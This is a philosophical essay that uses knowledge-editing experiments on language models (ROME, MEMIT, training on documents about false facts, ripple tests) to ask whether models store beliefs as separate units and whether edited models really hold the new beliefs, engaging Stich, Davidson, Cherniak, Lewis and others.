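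Training a model to take up new facts helps. Huang and colleagues built a system that looks up relevant edits in an external store, and used reinforcement learning to teach the model when to rely on them. The trained model relied on the new fact in 96.9% of its answers about images that contradicted the edit, and used it as an intermediate step in 96.9% of chained questions. However, the edits left its answers to unrelated questions about images unaffected only 68.1% of the time. Part of the reward was for overriding what the image shows, so the model learned to defer to the edit more than to weigh it.

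Sutradhar and Roger trained Qwen3-8B on documents about thousands of false facts. Each document followed a marked section of the prompt that stated its fact. They then put facts the model had never seen in the same section. On simple questions, the original model acted on such a fact without citing the prompt as its source in 9% of responses. This rose to 65% after training on 100 facts and 86% after training on 10,000. On questions about consequences and on rough estimates, the trained model used most kinds of unseen fact nearly as often as a model trained on documents about that one fact. It was weaker when a user pushed back. The unseen facts also came from the same generator as the training facts, which may inflate the results.

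These models seem to have learned a general habit of treating a stated fact as true and reasoning from it, so the ability to follow a fact's consequences depends at least partly on training. But the new fact was in the prompt, and models can reverse a sentence in the prompt that they can't reverse from memory. Neither system shows that practice in revising would help with a fact written into the weights, which is where the reversal curse and the matching gradients of a claim and its denial appear.

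## Do the editing results show that stored beliefs are separate units?

Neither the successes nor the failures of editing clearly show whether beliefs are separate units, because some failures come from the editing method and others from the way the model stores its facts. Experimenters can rewrite single facts, but this alone doesn't show that facts are separate units. Failures, such as when an edit's consequences don't follow or tracing doesn't show where to edit, don't by themselves show that facts aren't separate.

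### The argument from single rewrites

1. An experimenter can change one stored fact in a language model and leave the others as they were.
2. If one stored fact can change while the others stay as they were, stored facts are functionally discrete.
3. So a language model's stored facts are functionally discrete.

The middle premise, a conditional, is close to a definition, so the argument depends on whether edits do what the first premise claims. An edit might not change the *stored* fact, or it might change other stored facts.

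Evidence is growing that the old fact often survives an edit. *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing* (2025) examines "superficial" edits, after which certain prompts can still make a model give its original answer. In LLaMA3-8B-Instruct edited with ROME and MEMIT, the researchers found that some attention heads in the later layers still moved information about the original answer to the prompt's last position. Switching these heads off made the old answer less likely and the new one more likely, but only partly solved the problem.

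In *One Mask to Rule Them All* (2026), researchers trained a sparse mask, which blocks a small selection of weights, on a small set of edits. The same mask also restored the original answers for edited facts that were not used to train it. The researchers argue that this would be impossible if each edit's changes were specific to its own fact. They propose that ROME and MEMIT make the model attend too strongly to the edited subject, which keeps it from giving the original answer.

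A model edited to place the Space Needle in Paris may therefore still store Seattle. This matters because it is easy to change one answer even in a system that has no separate units. For example, a device attached to Network A could recognise the input for "Dogs have fur" and flip the output. This would change only that answer, and we would learn nothing about how the network stores the information. ROME is much less crude, since it changes weights the model already uses and its new answers hold up when the prompt is reworded. But if it works by suppressing old facts, its success mainly shows that an experimenter can *block* facts separately.

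The other facts don't all stay the same either. Even Henry loses a few neighbouring beliefs along with the one he forgets, but edits also disturb facts that nobody would give up in response to the new information, such as the Space Needle's height after an edit that puts it in another city. The opening premise is roughly true of the neighbouring subjects that Meng and colleagues tested in 2022, but not of other facts about the edited subject.

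### What happened to the massive retraining

ROME addresses a 1990 objection that Henry can learn where the car keys are just by hearing it, whereas a network like Ramsey and colleagues' network A would need massive retraining. Others, including Dennett, doubted that anyone could scale such networks up to a few thousand propositions. Ramsey and colleagues replied that they didn't need to defend the networks, because their claim was conditional. If the networks turned out to be hopeless, "we win by default", since a conditional with a false antecedent is true.

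Language models have dealt with the complaint about scale, and ROME adds a proposition by changing one matrix. Both developments make neural networks more credible as models of memory, which supports the "if" part of the 1990 claim. But the ease of inserting a single proposition also gives the eliminativist less reason to conclude that such networks contain nothing resembling a single belief.

However, the complaint still applies, because a model often can't use a fact inserted by ROME in a chain of reasoning, whereas Henry can act on what he heard by opening the refrigerator. To get a model to use a false fact more widely, Slocum and colleagues needed tens of thousands of documents per fact. Models can pick up a fact from one sentence in the prompt, but they don't store it. Nobody seems to have shown that a language model can hear something once, keep it, and use it in new contexts, as Henry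 does, without an outside store to hold the fact.

### The argument from missed consequences

1. After an edit, a language model often fails to change the facts that follow from the new one.
2. If its beliefs were separate units, changing one would bring the right consequences with it.
3. So its beliefs are not separate units.

This is a bad inference, for a reason given in the 1990 paper. If we tell Henry that the keys are in the refrigerator, Ramsey and colleagues write, he may come to believe that they aren't in the ignition or in his jacket pocket, "But then again he may not." He could even go on searching the bedroom for a long time while believing they are in the refrigerator. In a footnote they cite Cherniak, who observes that such absent-mindedness is common in literature and ordinary life, sometimes with disastrous results. In folk psychology, beliefs *typically* cause the beliefs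 that follow from them, but a belief that sometimes fails to do so is still a separate belief.

In *Do Language Models Have Beliefs?*, Hase, Diab and colleagues (2021) asked two easily confused questions about updating a belief: whether the update correctly changes other beliefs that the new one entails, and whether it wrongly changes unrelated ones. The answer to the first depends largely on how well the model draws inferences, so the second is more relevant to whether beliefs are functionally discrete.

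Missed consequences don't by themselves show that beliefs are separate either, because that depends on what the model answers instead. In an archive with one fact on each card, a question about a consequence gets the old answer if nobody updates the other cards, and the right one if a competent clerk does. But we wouldn't expect rewriting the card on Prince's siblings to smudge the card on his mother.

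In a store like Network A, the same weights serve every fact, so changing them to alter one fact should affect the others in ways that have nothing to do with logic. We would expect scattered errors, some of them about unrelated matters. Ramsey and colleagues didn't make this prediction. Their Network B has very different weights but stores the original sixteen propositions as well as A does, because it was trained on all seventeen. Errors should scatter when someone adds a fact without rehearsing the old ones. ROME never rehearses them, and relies on the covariance of ordinary keys to keep the disturbance small.

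So the kind of failure is more informative than the rate. A model that misses 90% of an edit's consequences because it keeps its old answers looks more like a store of separate beliefs than one that misses 30% and gives nonsense instead. The findings here are mixed. Most of the failures that Cohen and colleagues sorted by hand were abstentions or noise, which fits shared storage, although their categories exaggerate the proportion. In the artificial world that Hase and colleagues built, the model's answers about dependent facts looked like those of a model that had kept its old ones.

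Some of the scatter also comes from the editing method. *Revealing and Mitigating Over-Attention in Knowledge Editing* (2025) reports that after an edit, attention drifts toward the edited subject. The researchers suspected that the search for a new value vector was producing vectors that attract a lot of attention because this is an easy way to force out the new answer. They repeated the search without letting it optimize the vector's effect on the attention weights. Facts that were easy to edit could still be edited, with good specificity. The success rate fell a lot for facts that were hard to edit, which had also suffered more specificity failures under the original methods.

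For the easy facts, then, at least some of the disturbance came from the editing method, and a more careful edit avoided it. The hard facts may be more entangled with other facts, or this kind of edit may have no good way to reach them. The mask experiment also points to a mechanism shared by many edits, so a pattern of errors that recurs after every ROME edit may come from ROME rather than from how the model stores beliefs. Measurements on unedited weights, such as the similar gradients of a claim and its denial, avoid this problem.

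### The argument from failed tracing

1. Causal tracing doesn't predict which layer is best for editing a particular fact.
2. If the fact had a location, tracing would find it, and an edit there would work best.
3. So the fact has no location.
4. Whatever has no location is not a separate unit.

This argument leads to the view in *A Philosophy of Model Editing*, a 2026 post on the blog of the machine-learning conference ICLR, that "A fact is not stored; it is enacted." According to the post, no particular place in a model holds the fact that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris. Many routes through the model's layers lead to "Paris", and a single update rarely blocks them all, so forgetting is closer to suppression than to deletion.

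That may be a fair description of language models, but the tracing results don't establish it. If a strong edit at one layer can override the others, edits could succeed at nearly every layer even if the fact were stored in only one place. Tracing could also miss a location that exists, because it compares layers. A fact stored in a fixed set of weights scattered over twenty layers would have a definite location, but comparing layers wouldn't find it. Boglioni and colleagues built models with facts stored this way, and the usual methods for removing facts mostly missed those locations.

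The last step of the argument is worse. It treats two properties as one:

- A fact has a *discrete place* if some part of the model stores it and nothing else.
- A fact has a *discrete causal role* if it can be active while other facts are idle, and if it can disappear while they remain.

A belief needs only its own causal role to be functionally discrete, as Egan's sickle cell gene and the sentences a word processor scatters across memory illustrate. But the scattered sentences still don't share memory addresses, and it is harder to tell whether two facts are discrete when they use exactly the same weights.

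### Two facts in four weights

Consider a memory like the one that ROME assumes, with keys and values of two entries each. Fact 1 has the key (0.6, 0.8) and the value (1, 2). Fact 2 has the key (0.8, −0.6) and the value (2, 1). To store them, multiply each value by its key to get a table of four numbers, then add the two tables:

| Weight | From fact 1 | From fact 2 | Stored weight |
|---|---|---|---|
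| Row 1, column 1 | 0.6 | 1.6 | 2.2 |
| Row 1, column 2 | 0.8 | −1.2 | −0.4 |
| Row 2, column 1 | 1.2 | 0.8 | 2.0 |
| Row 2, column 2 | 1.6 | −0.6 | 1.0 |

Every weight helps to store both facts, so neither fact has a place of its own. But the memory returns (1, 2) for the first key and (2, 1) for the second, exactly as it should. In general, if the memory holds pairs of keys kᵢ and values vᵢ, its response to a key k is

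Wk = Σ vᵢ (kᵢ · k).

Each stored pair contributes to the response in proportion to the overlap between its key and the key in the question. The two keys are perpendicular, so fact 2 contributes nothing to the response to a question about fact 1. Subtracting fact 1's column of the table deletes that fact. This changes all four weights, and the memory then returns (0, 0) for the first key but still returns (2, 1) for the second.

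Ramsey and colleagues claimed that nobody could say which of a network's dispositions was active and which was idle. In this small memory, we can tell by computing the overlaps. Forster and Saidel attack the same claim in *Connectionism and the Fate of Folk Psychology* (1994). They take the 1990 argument to assume that if the units and connections that encode one representation are active, then every representation encoded in them is active too, and they offer a network as a counterexample. The storage in the table above is about as mixed as it could be, so our example avoids one worry about such counterexamples, that the features that behave discretely might not be truly distributed.

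Still, the example supports separate beliefs less than it seems to, because a third fact would have to overlap with at least one of these two, and real models also have almost no unused directions. A fact will then contribute a little even to unrelated questions, so whether it is active or idle is a matter of degree.

The same four weights also result from storing the value (2.2, 2.0) under the key (1, 0) and the value (−0.4, 1.0) under the key (0, 1), so the weights don't show which pair of facts is the real one. The reason to favour facts 1 and 2 is that the rest of the system sends their keys to this memory when someone asks a question. So if stored facts are separate, their separateness depends on how the model uses its weights, and inspecting the weights alone won't reveal it.

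Haybron (2000), in *The Causal and Explanatory Role of Information Stored in Connectionist Networks*, distinguishes spreading each item of information across a network from storing many items on top of one another, though the two tend to occur together. He argues that if it is a problem to explain a network's behaviour by citing particular stored information, the problem comes from the overlap, not the spreading. He also argues that even overlap doesn't rule out such explanations. Evidence that a fact is spread over many layers therefore matters less to the dispute than evidence about whether facts overlap.

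### Which belief did the work?

Haybron builds on a proposal by Andy Clark. Stephen Stich, who co-wrote the 1990 paper, discussed it in *Do True Believers Exist?*, part of a joint symposium called *Radical Ascent* (1991). According to Stich, Clark accepted that it must make sense to ask whether a particular belief caused a particular action, but denied that this requires a separate inner state for each belief. The test is to ask what would have happened without the belief. If you see a car crash and call emergency services, your belief that there was a crash caused the call, because you wouldn't have called without it. Your belief that cats have fur didn't cause it, because you would have called anyway. This test works even if beliefs are stored in a way that is, in Clark's phrase, "inextricably mushy".

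Stich objected to this test with an example about Inspector Clouseau. Suppose Clouseau inferred that the butler was lying from his belief about the train, while his belief about the hotel played no part. Without the train belief, he might still have drawn the conclusion, because the hotel belief might then have come to mind and led him to it. The test would then wrongly imply that the train belief was not a cause. Stich adds that such cases are common, since people often have several beliefs that could lead to the same conclusion. The 1990 paper gives a similar example about action. Alice wants to send e-mail and to talk to her research assistant, and she can do both at her office. She goes there, but only one of these desires may have moved her.

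In 1991 this could only be imagined. With a language model, an experimenter can try to remove a fact and run the same prompt again, and can also get around Stich's objection. Suppose a model concludes that the butler is lying whenever its support for this reaches 1. In the actual run, the fact about the train supplies 1 and the fact about the hotel supplies 0, because the model uses the hotel fact only if it finds nothing about the train. If the experimenter deletes only the train fact, the hotel fact supplies 1 and the conclusion stands, as Stich feared. If the experimenter also holds the hotel fact's contribution at 0, its value in the actual run, the conclusion disappears. Deleting the hotel fact while holding the train fact's contribution at 1 changes nothing, so the train fact, not the hotel fact, caused the conclusion.

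Meng and colleagues used a similar technique when they froze the outputs of some blocks and restored the states that fed into them. The hard part is holding one fact's contribution fixed while the other varies. If the two overlap heavily, nobody can do this cleanly, and the question about Clouseau no longer has a clear answer, much as Ramsey and colleagues said. Whether the experiment is possible would itself be evidence about whether the beliefs are separate, and the result could differ between pairs of facts.

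Clark also argues in *Beyond Eliminativism* that a good higher-level description can group physically different mechanisms, and that talk of beliefs may do this even if beliefs don't correspond to discrete inner states. This addresses the complaint that the many networks storing "dogs have fur" have nothing in common that a connectionist could describe. The ROME results are a partial answer to that complaint, because the same editing method works on GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, whose weights are entirely different. But the method includes searching for whatever vector produces the desired answer, so what the models share is still defined mostly by their behaviour.

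By then Stich himself had lost confidence in a larger part of the 1990 argument. Even if folk psychology is wrong about functional discreteness, we need a theory of what the word "belief" refers to before we can conclude that there are no beliefs. If a word refers only to things that fit nearly everything a theory claims about them, then small mistakes in the theory are enough to eliminate almost anything. On the more relaxed account that William Lycan favoured, it is hard to see how anything could be eliminated, and one might as well say that phlogiston exists and is really oxygen. In 1990 Stich and his co-authors had looked for a position in between. A year later he thought that no theory of reference was correct for such cases, and that the claim "there are no beliefs" was probably neither true nor false. If he is right, editing experiments can be evidence for or against propositional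 modularity, but they can't establish eliminativism.

### Budding on tacit knowledge

Budding's *What Do Large Language Models Know?* (2025) gives the fullest philosophical argument that editing results reveal something like separate facts. She adopts Martin Davies's 1990 account of tacit knowledge, which covers cases between a system that looks up explicit rules and one whose behaviour merely happens to fit them. An image classifier that sorts cats from dogs may fit the rules "pointy ears mean cat" and "slitted pupils mean cat" equally well, and you can't tell from its successes alone which rule, if either, guides it. Quine had raised this problem against Chomsky's claim that speakers tacitly know the grammar of their language.

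Davies's answer is to look at causes inside the system. Budding illustrates it with a toy network that completes prompts about tourist attractions with "Paris" or "Berlin". Three conditions must hold before the network tacitly knows that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris:

- **Semantic description.** The inputs and outputs must mean something, which is easy to grant when they are words.
- **Causal systematicity.** All the prompts about the Eiffel Tower's location must lead to "Paris" through one shared internal cause, which Davies calls a causal common factor. A network that had memorised each prompt separately would fail this condition.
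- **Syntactic structure.** The prompts must have some property in common that sends them all to that cause.

Davies thought that networks with distributed representations fail the condition on syntactic structure. A network's pattern of activation for "coffee" differs between "drinking coffee" and "a cup of coffee", so the two patterns share no single property that could make both engage the same causal process. Budding replies that the account doesn't need an identical property. Language models represent similar inputs by nearby vectors, and nearness is enough for the model to process them in similar ways. She may concede too much by accepting that there is no identical property, because GPT-J starts from the same vector for a given token in every sentence. Prompts that name the Eiffel Tower therefore do share an identical property before the first layer, though prompts that only describe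 the tower don't.

Budding uses ROME's results to assess causal systematicity. Intervening on a common factor should change every answer that depends on it and no others, while intervening on one memorised prompt should change only the answer to that prompt. ROME's edits also changed the answers to reworded prompts and mostly left answers about neighbouring subjects alone, so she regards them as "compelling" but preliminary evidence of common factors. She is cautious because the scores were not perfect, the factors may share units with one another, and a factor may be spread redundantly over several layers. That redundancy could explain why tracing is a poor guide to editing.

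Two further problems look more serious than the ones on her list. The first is that the edit itself may create the common cause behind the answers to different wordings. ROME makes one block add a new vector at the last token of the subject's name, and every prompt that names the subject contains that token. The new answer would therefore carry over to rewordings even if the unedited model had memorised a separate route for each one. Removing a fact would be a better test than inserting one, because a removal works across wordings only if they already shared a cause.

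The toy network also can't show how large the units are. It answers only one question about each landmark, so a cause for "the Eiffel Tower" can't be distinguished from a cause for "the Eiffel Tower is in Paris". In a real model the two differ. Edits to one fact about a subject often disturb others, so the unit that ROME acts on may be closer to the subject than to the fact. But the reversed form of a fact needs its own edit, so in that respect the units are smaller than facts. A model may well have common factors that don't match the propositions we use to describe its beliefs.

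### The findings against three views

In the table below, separate storage means that each fact has an entry that no other fact uses. Shared storage means that facts are mixed as thoroughly as in Network A, so nobody can change one without changing others. On the intermediate view, facts share weights but their keys overlap to different degrees, so a fact can be nearly independent of a second fact and closely tied to a third.

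| Finding | Separate storage | Shared storage | Intermediate view |
|---|---|---|---|
| An edit holds under rewording and spares most neighbouring subjects | Expected | Unexpected | Expected where keys differ |
| Other facts about the edited subject often change | Unexpected | Expected, but no more than for other facts | Expected, because they share a key |
| Failures on consequences include old answers, abstentions and wrong answers | Old answers only | Mostly wrong answers | A mixture |
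| Facts with more overlap move more when one of them changes | No movement | Movement nearly everywhere | Expected |
| Protecting old keys makes long series of edits less harmful | No protection needed | Little benefit | Expected |
| A claim and its denial rise together | Unexpected | Possible | Possible |
| Tracing doesn't pick out the best layer for a fact | Unexpected if each fact has its own layer | Expected | No prediction |

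The intermediate view fits the results best, partly because it is the vaguest. It is compatible with almost any mixture of failures, so the mixture in RippleEdits does little to confirm it. A serious test requires measuring the overlap between two facts in advance and predicting how much an edit to one will disturb the other. Baser and colleagues did this with some success, but their evidence is correlational and comes from the same family of editors as most of the other rows.

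### An experiment without an editor

A better experiment would compare Networks A and B again but fix the original's two flaws. It would start both networks from the same weights and test what happens when one proposition is removed.

1. Make three copies of a trained model and continue training each on the same ordinary text in the same order. Mix in documents about an invented fact *p* for one copy, documents about *p* and a second invented fact *q* for another, and neutral documents for the third.
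2. Subtract the weights of the neutral copy from those of the copy that learned only *p*. The difference is the change that learning *p* made.
3. Subtract this difference from the copy that learned both facts, and test what it still knows.

This experiment does to a language model what the nap did to Henry. It doesn't search for a value vector, so the attention shortcut that ROME exploits can't produce the result. The experimenter should ask about *p* in wordings that never appeared in the documents, to tell a common cause from memorised sentences, as Budding suggests. They should also check whether the model relearns *p* faster than a fact it was never trained on, which would mean that the subtraction had only hidden *p*.

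The choice of *q* matters most. Some pairs of facts should be logically connected, such as where a woman works and where her employer has its headquarters, and others should be unrelated. Within each group, some pairs should overlap heavily in the model's activations before this training begins, and some hardly at all. If storage is separate, the subtraction should leave *q* intact in every case. If storage is shared as in Network A, the subtraction should damage *q* in every case. On the intermediate view, it should damage *q* where the overlap is high, whether or not the facts are connected. If it damaged *q* mainly where the facts were logically connected, whatever their overlap, that would count against all three views, because the model would be organising its facts by their logical connections.

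The experimenter could use the same copies to test Clouseau's case, with *p* and *q* as two facts that each support the same conclusion, by removing one fact while holding the other's contribution fixed. Two controls would show whether the method can distinguish separate storage from shared storage. The method should classify storage as separate in a model trained using Boglioni and colleagues' method, which reserves different weights for different facts, and as shared in Network A, which has four hidden units.

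## Does a model that misses the consequences hold the belief at all?

Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues edited a small GPT-2 to place the Louvre in Rome. Suppose the edited model answers "Rome" when asked which city the museum is in, but recommends line 1 of the Paris Metro when a visitor asks for directions. The Metro answer is hypothetical, but ripple tests find many mistakes of this kind. Does this model believe that the Louvre is in Rome? If it doesn't, the edit changed an answer without producing a new belief, and there may never have been a belief to edit.

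Under the provisional definition of a belief as stored information that guides a model's answers, the edited model has the belief. It is less clear whether it has the belief in the full sense, the way a person believes something about the Louvre.

### Mrs T and the dog under the oak

Stich described the best-known case of this kind in 1983, seven years before he co-wrote the paper on propositional modularity. As a young woman, Mrs T was shocked by the assassination of President McKinley and often talked about it later. In old age she gradually lost her memory. Shortly before her death, when asked what had happened to McKinley, she could still answer that he was assassinated. But she no longer knew what an assassination is, whether its victims die, or whether McKinley was alive or dead.

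Stich expects us to agree that by then she no longer believed that McKinley was assassinated, although she could still say the sentence. His chapter *Some Evidence Against Narrow Causal Accounts of Belief* uses such cases to argue that how we describe a belief depends partly on the person's other beliefs, a view called holism about content.

Some state in Mrs T survived the loss of almost all her related beliefs and still caused her to give the old answer, so it looks functionally discrete. But it seems to have lost its meaning, which is another of the three requirements of propositional modularity. An edited fact could likewise be separate from a model's other facts without being a belief.

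Davidson defended a more general version of the claim. In a 1982 paper he discussed a dog that chases a cat and barks up an oak, although the cat has climbed a nearby maple. He sees no reason to say that the dog has a belief about a tree unless it also has many other beliefs, such as that trees grow or that they need soil and water, though he accepts that there is no fixed list. *The Relevance of Radical Interpretation*, a paper on Davidson's philosophy, explains that he also held that nobody can attribute beliefs correctly without being sensitive to norms of coherence and rationality. On his view, people can make mistakes, but only if their beliefs are largely coherent.

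Applied to the Louvre, the argument goes like this:

1. A state is the belief that the Louvre is in Rome only if enough related beliefs accompany it.
2. The edited model lacks many of them, since it still recommends the Paris Metro and still places the museum beside the Seine.
3. So the edited model does not believe that the Louvre is in Rome.

### Missing beliefs and conflicting beliefs

Unlike Mrs T, who had lost the beliefs that gave the word "assassinated" its meaning for her, the edited model can still answer questions about what a museum is, where Rome is and what it means for a building to be in a city. Its problem is that some of its other beliefs conflict with the new one. But the Metro answer conflicts with the new state only if that state is about where the Louvre is. Anyone who accuses the model of contradicting itself has therefore accepted that the state has the content that,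 according to the argument, it lacks.

The answer also depends on how many of the model's background beliefs we count. One edit leaves most of a model's answers unchanged, so the model as a whole may be about as coherent as before, but the damage is worse close to the edited subject. A defender of the argument can say that these nearby beliefs are the ones that matter for what a state is about.

The side effects of edits support the argument better than the missed consequences do. A person who thinks the Louvre is in Rome has no reason to conclude that Obama was born there, but just mentioning the museum pushed the small GPT-2 towards that answer. The mistake suggests that the edit linked two words, which is not the same as giving the model a belief about where a building is. The documents that Slocum and colleagues used seem to have produced something closer to a belief, since a model could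 apply the false baking temperature to tasks that didn't mention it.

Stich would not expect this question to have a sharp answer. He writes in *Reply to Egan* that, on his 1983 account, descriptions of what people believe are vague and depend on the context, on who is giving the description, and on how similar that person's outlook is to the believer's. On this account, someone who only wants to predict the model's quiz answers could fairly say that it thinks the Louvre is in Rome, while a travel agent would have good reason not to say so.

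### People miss consequences too

Long before Alexander Fleming discovered penicillin, many microbiologists knew that moulds cause clear spots in bacterial cultures and that a clear spot means no bacteria are growing there. Yet, as Christopher Cherniak points out in *Minimal Rationality* (1986), they didn't consider that moulds might release something that kills bacteria. Nobody concludes from this that they lacked either belief.

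People also keep using information they know to be false. In a 1994 experiment, Johnson and Seifert gave participants short reports about a warehouse fire. An early report blamed a closet containing oil paint and gas cylinders, and a later correction stated that the closet had been empty. Participants then answered questions such as what could have caused the explosions. Many who remembered the correction still mentioned the paint and gas. The correction worked better when the reports also supplied another cause, such as arson. In a 2012 review of such experiments, Lewandowsky and colleagues concluded that a correction at most halves the number of references to the false information.

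This is quite close to the Louvre case. When asked directly, the participants know that the closet was empty, but they explain the fire as if it had been full.

People can get even simple logical relations wrong. In 1983 Tversky and Kahneman described a woman called Linda, who had been a politically active student, and asked 142 students which was more probable: that she was a bank teller, or that she was a bank teller active in the feminist movement. Of the students, 85% chose the second, which can't be more probable because every bank teller in the feminist movement is also a bank teller.

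So missing some consequences is compatible with having beliefs. But people rarely miss the most immediate consequences, which limits the comparison with models. Someone who believed that the Louvre was in Rome would be unlikely to take the Paris Metro to get there.

### Minimal rationality

Cherniak attributes such failures to people's limited time and computational ability, which he calls the finitary predicament. For example, checking by brute force whether a hundred independent claims are consistent would mean going through 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, combinations of true and false. A machine that checked a billion billion of them every second would need about 40,000 years.

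He therefore requires much less of a believer than Davidson seems to. A believer must make *some* of the apparently appropriate inferences and sometimes remove an inconsistency, but need not do either every time. Hase and colleagues similarly argue that a language model acting in the world would never pursue its other goals if it spent all its effort on keeping its beliefs coherent. They knew of no study that compared editing methods given the same amount of computation.

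By Cherniak's standard, the model that learned the baking temperature from documents probably holds the belief. The case is less clear for models edited with ROME. After such edits, GPT-J still answered a small share of MQuAKE's chained questions correctly. That might count as drawing "some" of the consequences, but a model could also get a few answers right by luck.

The standard also requires deciding which inferences a believer can be expected to make. Eric Schwitzgebel discusses a version of this problem for people in *Representational Realism and the Problem of Tacit Belief* (2025). If Cynthia believes there are a few beers in her fridge, she presumably also believes there are fewer than 100, fewer than 101, and so on without end. She can't have stored each belief separately, so some philosophers distinguish a few stored "core" beliefs from "tacit" ones that a person can quickly derive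 from them.

Schwitzgebel objects that this view counts too much as belief. You can add the digits of 112 and quickly work out that it is not divisible by 3, but until you do, you are only disposed to believe it. He adds that if everything follows from a contradiction, then on this view someone who stores two contradictory beliefs tacitly believes everything. An edited model that stores both the old and new locations of the Louvre would be in this position.

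He also sees no evidence for a sharp line between core and tacit beliefs. If he is right, there is no sharp line between consequences that belong to a belief and those that take a further step of reasoning. A model that placed the Louvre in Rome but denied that it was in Italy would seem not to believe that the Louvre is in Rome, while a model that got only the Metro wrong might just have failed to reason further.

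### Beliefs in fragments

David Lewis reported that he had once believed three things about Princeton: that Nassau Street ran roughly east to west, that the nearby railway ran roughly north to south, and that the two were roughly parallel. These can't all be true. In 1982, he attributed the inconsistency to his beliefs being divided into fragments. Each fragment was consistent, but he used different ones in different situations and had never put them together.

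Elga and Rayo, who defend a later theory of this kind, describe someone who can't think of an English word that ends in "mt" but agrees at once that "dreamt" is one. This person can use the information to answer one question but not the other. The reversal curse leaves similar gaps in language models. Davidson divided the mind into parts to explain irrational behaviour, so even his view leaves room for some inconsistency.

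Stephens (2014), in *Framing the web*, argues that people could not revise their beliefs without such divisions. In his account, people revise beliefs using rules of thumb and specialised mental mechanisms that each use limited information. Revision finishes in a reasonable time, but some beliefs become practically impossible to revise, and some inconsistencies never go away.

On a fragmented view, the edited model could believe in one fragment that the Louvre is in Rome and in another that it is in Paris. The prompt would determine which belief guides the answer. This fits the finding that an edit often works when the prompt names its subject and fails when the model has to infer the subject.

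But almost any behaviour fits the theory if we allow enough fragments. Each of Lewis's fragments could guide many decisions, such as which way to turn and where to look for the station. If the Rome fragment guides only answers to rewordings of "Where is the Louvre?", calling it a belief explains very little. To make the theory testable, we would have to find a range of tasks in which the model uses the new location.

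### When norms of coherence apply to a model

Davidson's argument makes coherence a condition of having beliefs. In *Are Language Models Rational?*, Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024) ask instead when a model *should* be coherent. They call something irrational if it fails to meet a standard that applies to it, as a person with contradictory beliefs does, and arational if no such standard applies to it, as with a toaster.

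Hofweber and colleagues argue that truth is the standard of correctness for beliefs. If you falsely believe that you are the head chef of a French restaurant, your belief is defective just because it is false, while imagining the same thing would not be defective for that reason. A pretrained model has only learned to predict text, so even if its internal states represent the world, they do what they are supposed to do whenever they help predict the next token, whether or not they are true. Hofweber and colleagues conclude that such a model doesn't generally have beliefs.

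Further training may give a model's internal states the function of being true, and so make them beliefs. Developers often train a model on human ratings of its answers, and these can reward truthfulness. Hofweber and colleagues think that connecting a model to the world through a camera, or training it only on text chosen for its truth, could have the same effect. They acknowledge that training on ratings has a weakness, since raters reward what they *believe* to be true.

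The same distinction determines whether the norms of coherence apply. A pretrained model learns to predict text whose authors contradict one another, so coherence would make it worse at its task. People learn from a world that contains no contradictions, and a model trained to be truthful is trained to describe that same world, so the norms apply to it as well.

Norms also apply to how strongly a model believes something. To measure this, Hofweber and colleagues ask the model "Is it the case that *p*?" and add up the probabilities of every way of agreeing, *as*(*p*), and of every way of disagreeing, *ds*(*p*). The model's degree of belief, or credence, is

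cr(*p*) = *as*(*p*) / (*as*(*p*) + *ds*(*p*)).

Suppose that an edited model gives a probability of 0.42 to agreeing that the Louvre is in Rome and 0.18 to disagreeing, with the rest going to evasive replies. Its credence is 0.42/0.60, or 0.7. Suppose that its credence that the Louvre is *not* in Rome is 0.6. The two should add up to 1. (Edits can produce this kind of mismatch, because a claim and its denial tend to rise together.)

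James Joyce showed in 1998 why this is a defect for anyone who aims at the truth. We can score each credence by its squared distance from 1 if the claim is true and from 0 if it is false, and add the scores, so a lower total is better. With credences of 0.7 and 0.4, the model scores 0.3² + 0.6² = 0.45 if the Louvre is in Rome and 0.7² + 0.4² = 0.65 if it isn't. A credence of 0.55 in both claims would score 0.405 and 0.605, which is better in either case. Joyce proved that incoherent credences can always be improved on in this way, and that coherent ones cannot.

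Hofweber and colleagues do not regard an edit as a rational change of mind, because it is imposed on the model from outside and they doubt that today's models have anything that counts as evidence. But they think a model that aims at truth should have coherent beliefs after the edit, however it acquired them.

Much of the early evidence from editing experiments comes from GPT-2 XL, GPT-J and GPT-NeoX, which were only pretrained. On this account, they generally had no beliefs before or after the edits, and they broke no norm when they missed a consequence. Ripple failures in models such as GPT-4.1-mini, which developers trained further to answer questions, are better candidates for irrationality.

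Even then, it is unclear whether a model that contradicts itself is failing to be coherent or succeeding at imitating contradictory text. Separating the two requires training text whose coherence the experimenter controls, like the artificial corpus that Hase and colleagues built. Hofweber and colleagues report that the model's probabilities tracked how incoherent that corpus was, and they take this to favour the view that rational norms have some effect on models. But the result seems to fit imitation at least as well, because a model that simply learned its training text would do the same.

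### Simulators and databases

A model might also lack beliefs of its own because it represents the beliefs of many different people. In 2022 Jacob Andreas proposed that language models represent the speakers who might have written a text, and that beliefs belong only to these simulated speakers. Or a model might be a database, which stores whatever its developers put into it and doesn't aim to be consistent. Hase and colleagues discuss both possibilities as challenges to the idea that anyone can edit a model's beliefs. The table applies them to the Louvre example.

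| What the model is | Who believes that the Louvre is in Rome? | Why the Metro answer is wrong | Evidence that would support this view |
|---|---|---|---|
| An agent with its own beliefs | The model | It failed to revise its other beliefs | Training for truthfulness reduces contradictions |
| A simulator of speakers | One or more simulated speakers | The edit changed some speakers and missed others | Contradictions appear between kinds of text, rarely within one |
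| A database | Nobody | The developers changed one record and left related ones alone | Records that nobody changed stay as they were |

The simulator view explains why an edit might work in a quiz and fail in a travel guide, since the two texts suggest different writers. It explains contradictions within a single text less well. For example, the reasoning model that Slocum and colleagues tested once recalled the true baking temperature and then settled on the false one. Saying that the model was simulating a confused speaker would make the view compatible with any output.

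The database view makes inconsistency the developers' responsibility, and it easily explains missed consequences. Side effects are harder to explain, because changing one record in an ordinary database doesn't alter the others. A model could be a database with badly mixed storage, but then the comparison loses much of its appeal.

Hase and colleagues think that training on human ratings makes both views less plausible, because it rewards a model for being truthful and for not contradicting itself. They add that nobody knows how far this training goes towards giving a model its own beliefs. A missed consequence may therefore come from the editing method, from the model's limited ability to stay consistent, or from a remaining tendency to reproduce its training text.

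### What philosophers concluded in 2025 and 2026

Philosophers disagree about whether language models have beliefs at all. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, describe views ranging from dismissing talk of a model's beliefs as a mistake, to treating it as a useful fiction, to taking it literally. They also warn against concluding that a model can only predict tokens because it was trained to predict them. Hofweber and colleagues mostly avoid this error, since they grant that a pretrained model may represent the world and deny only that its representations aim at truth.

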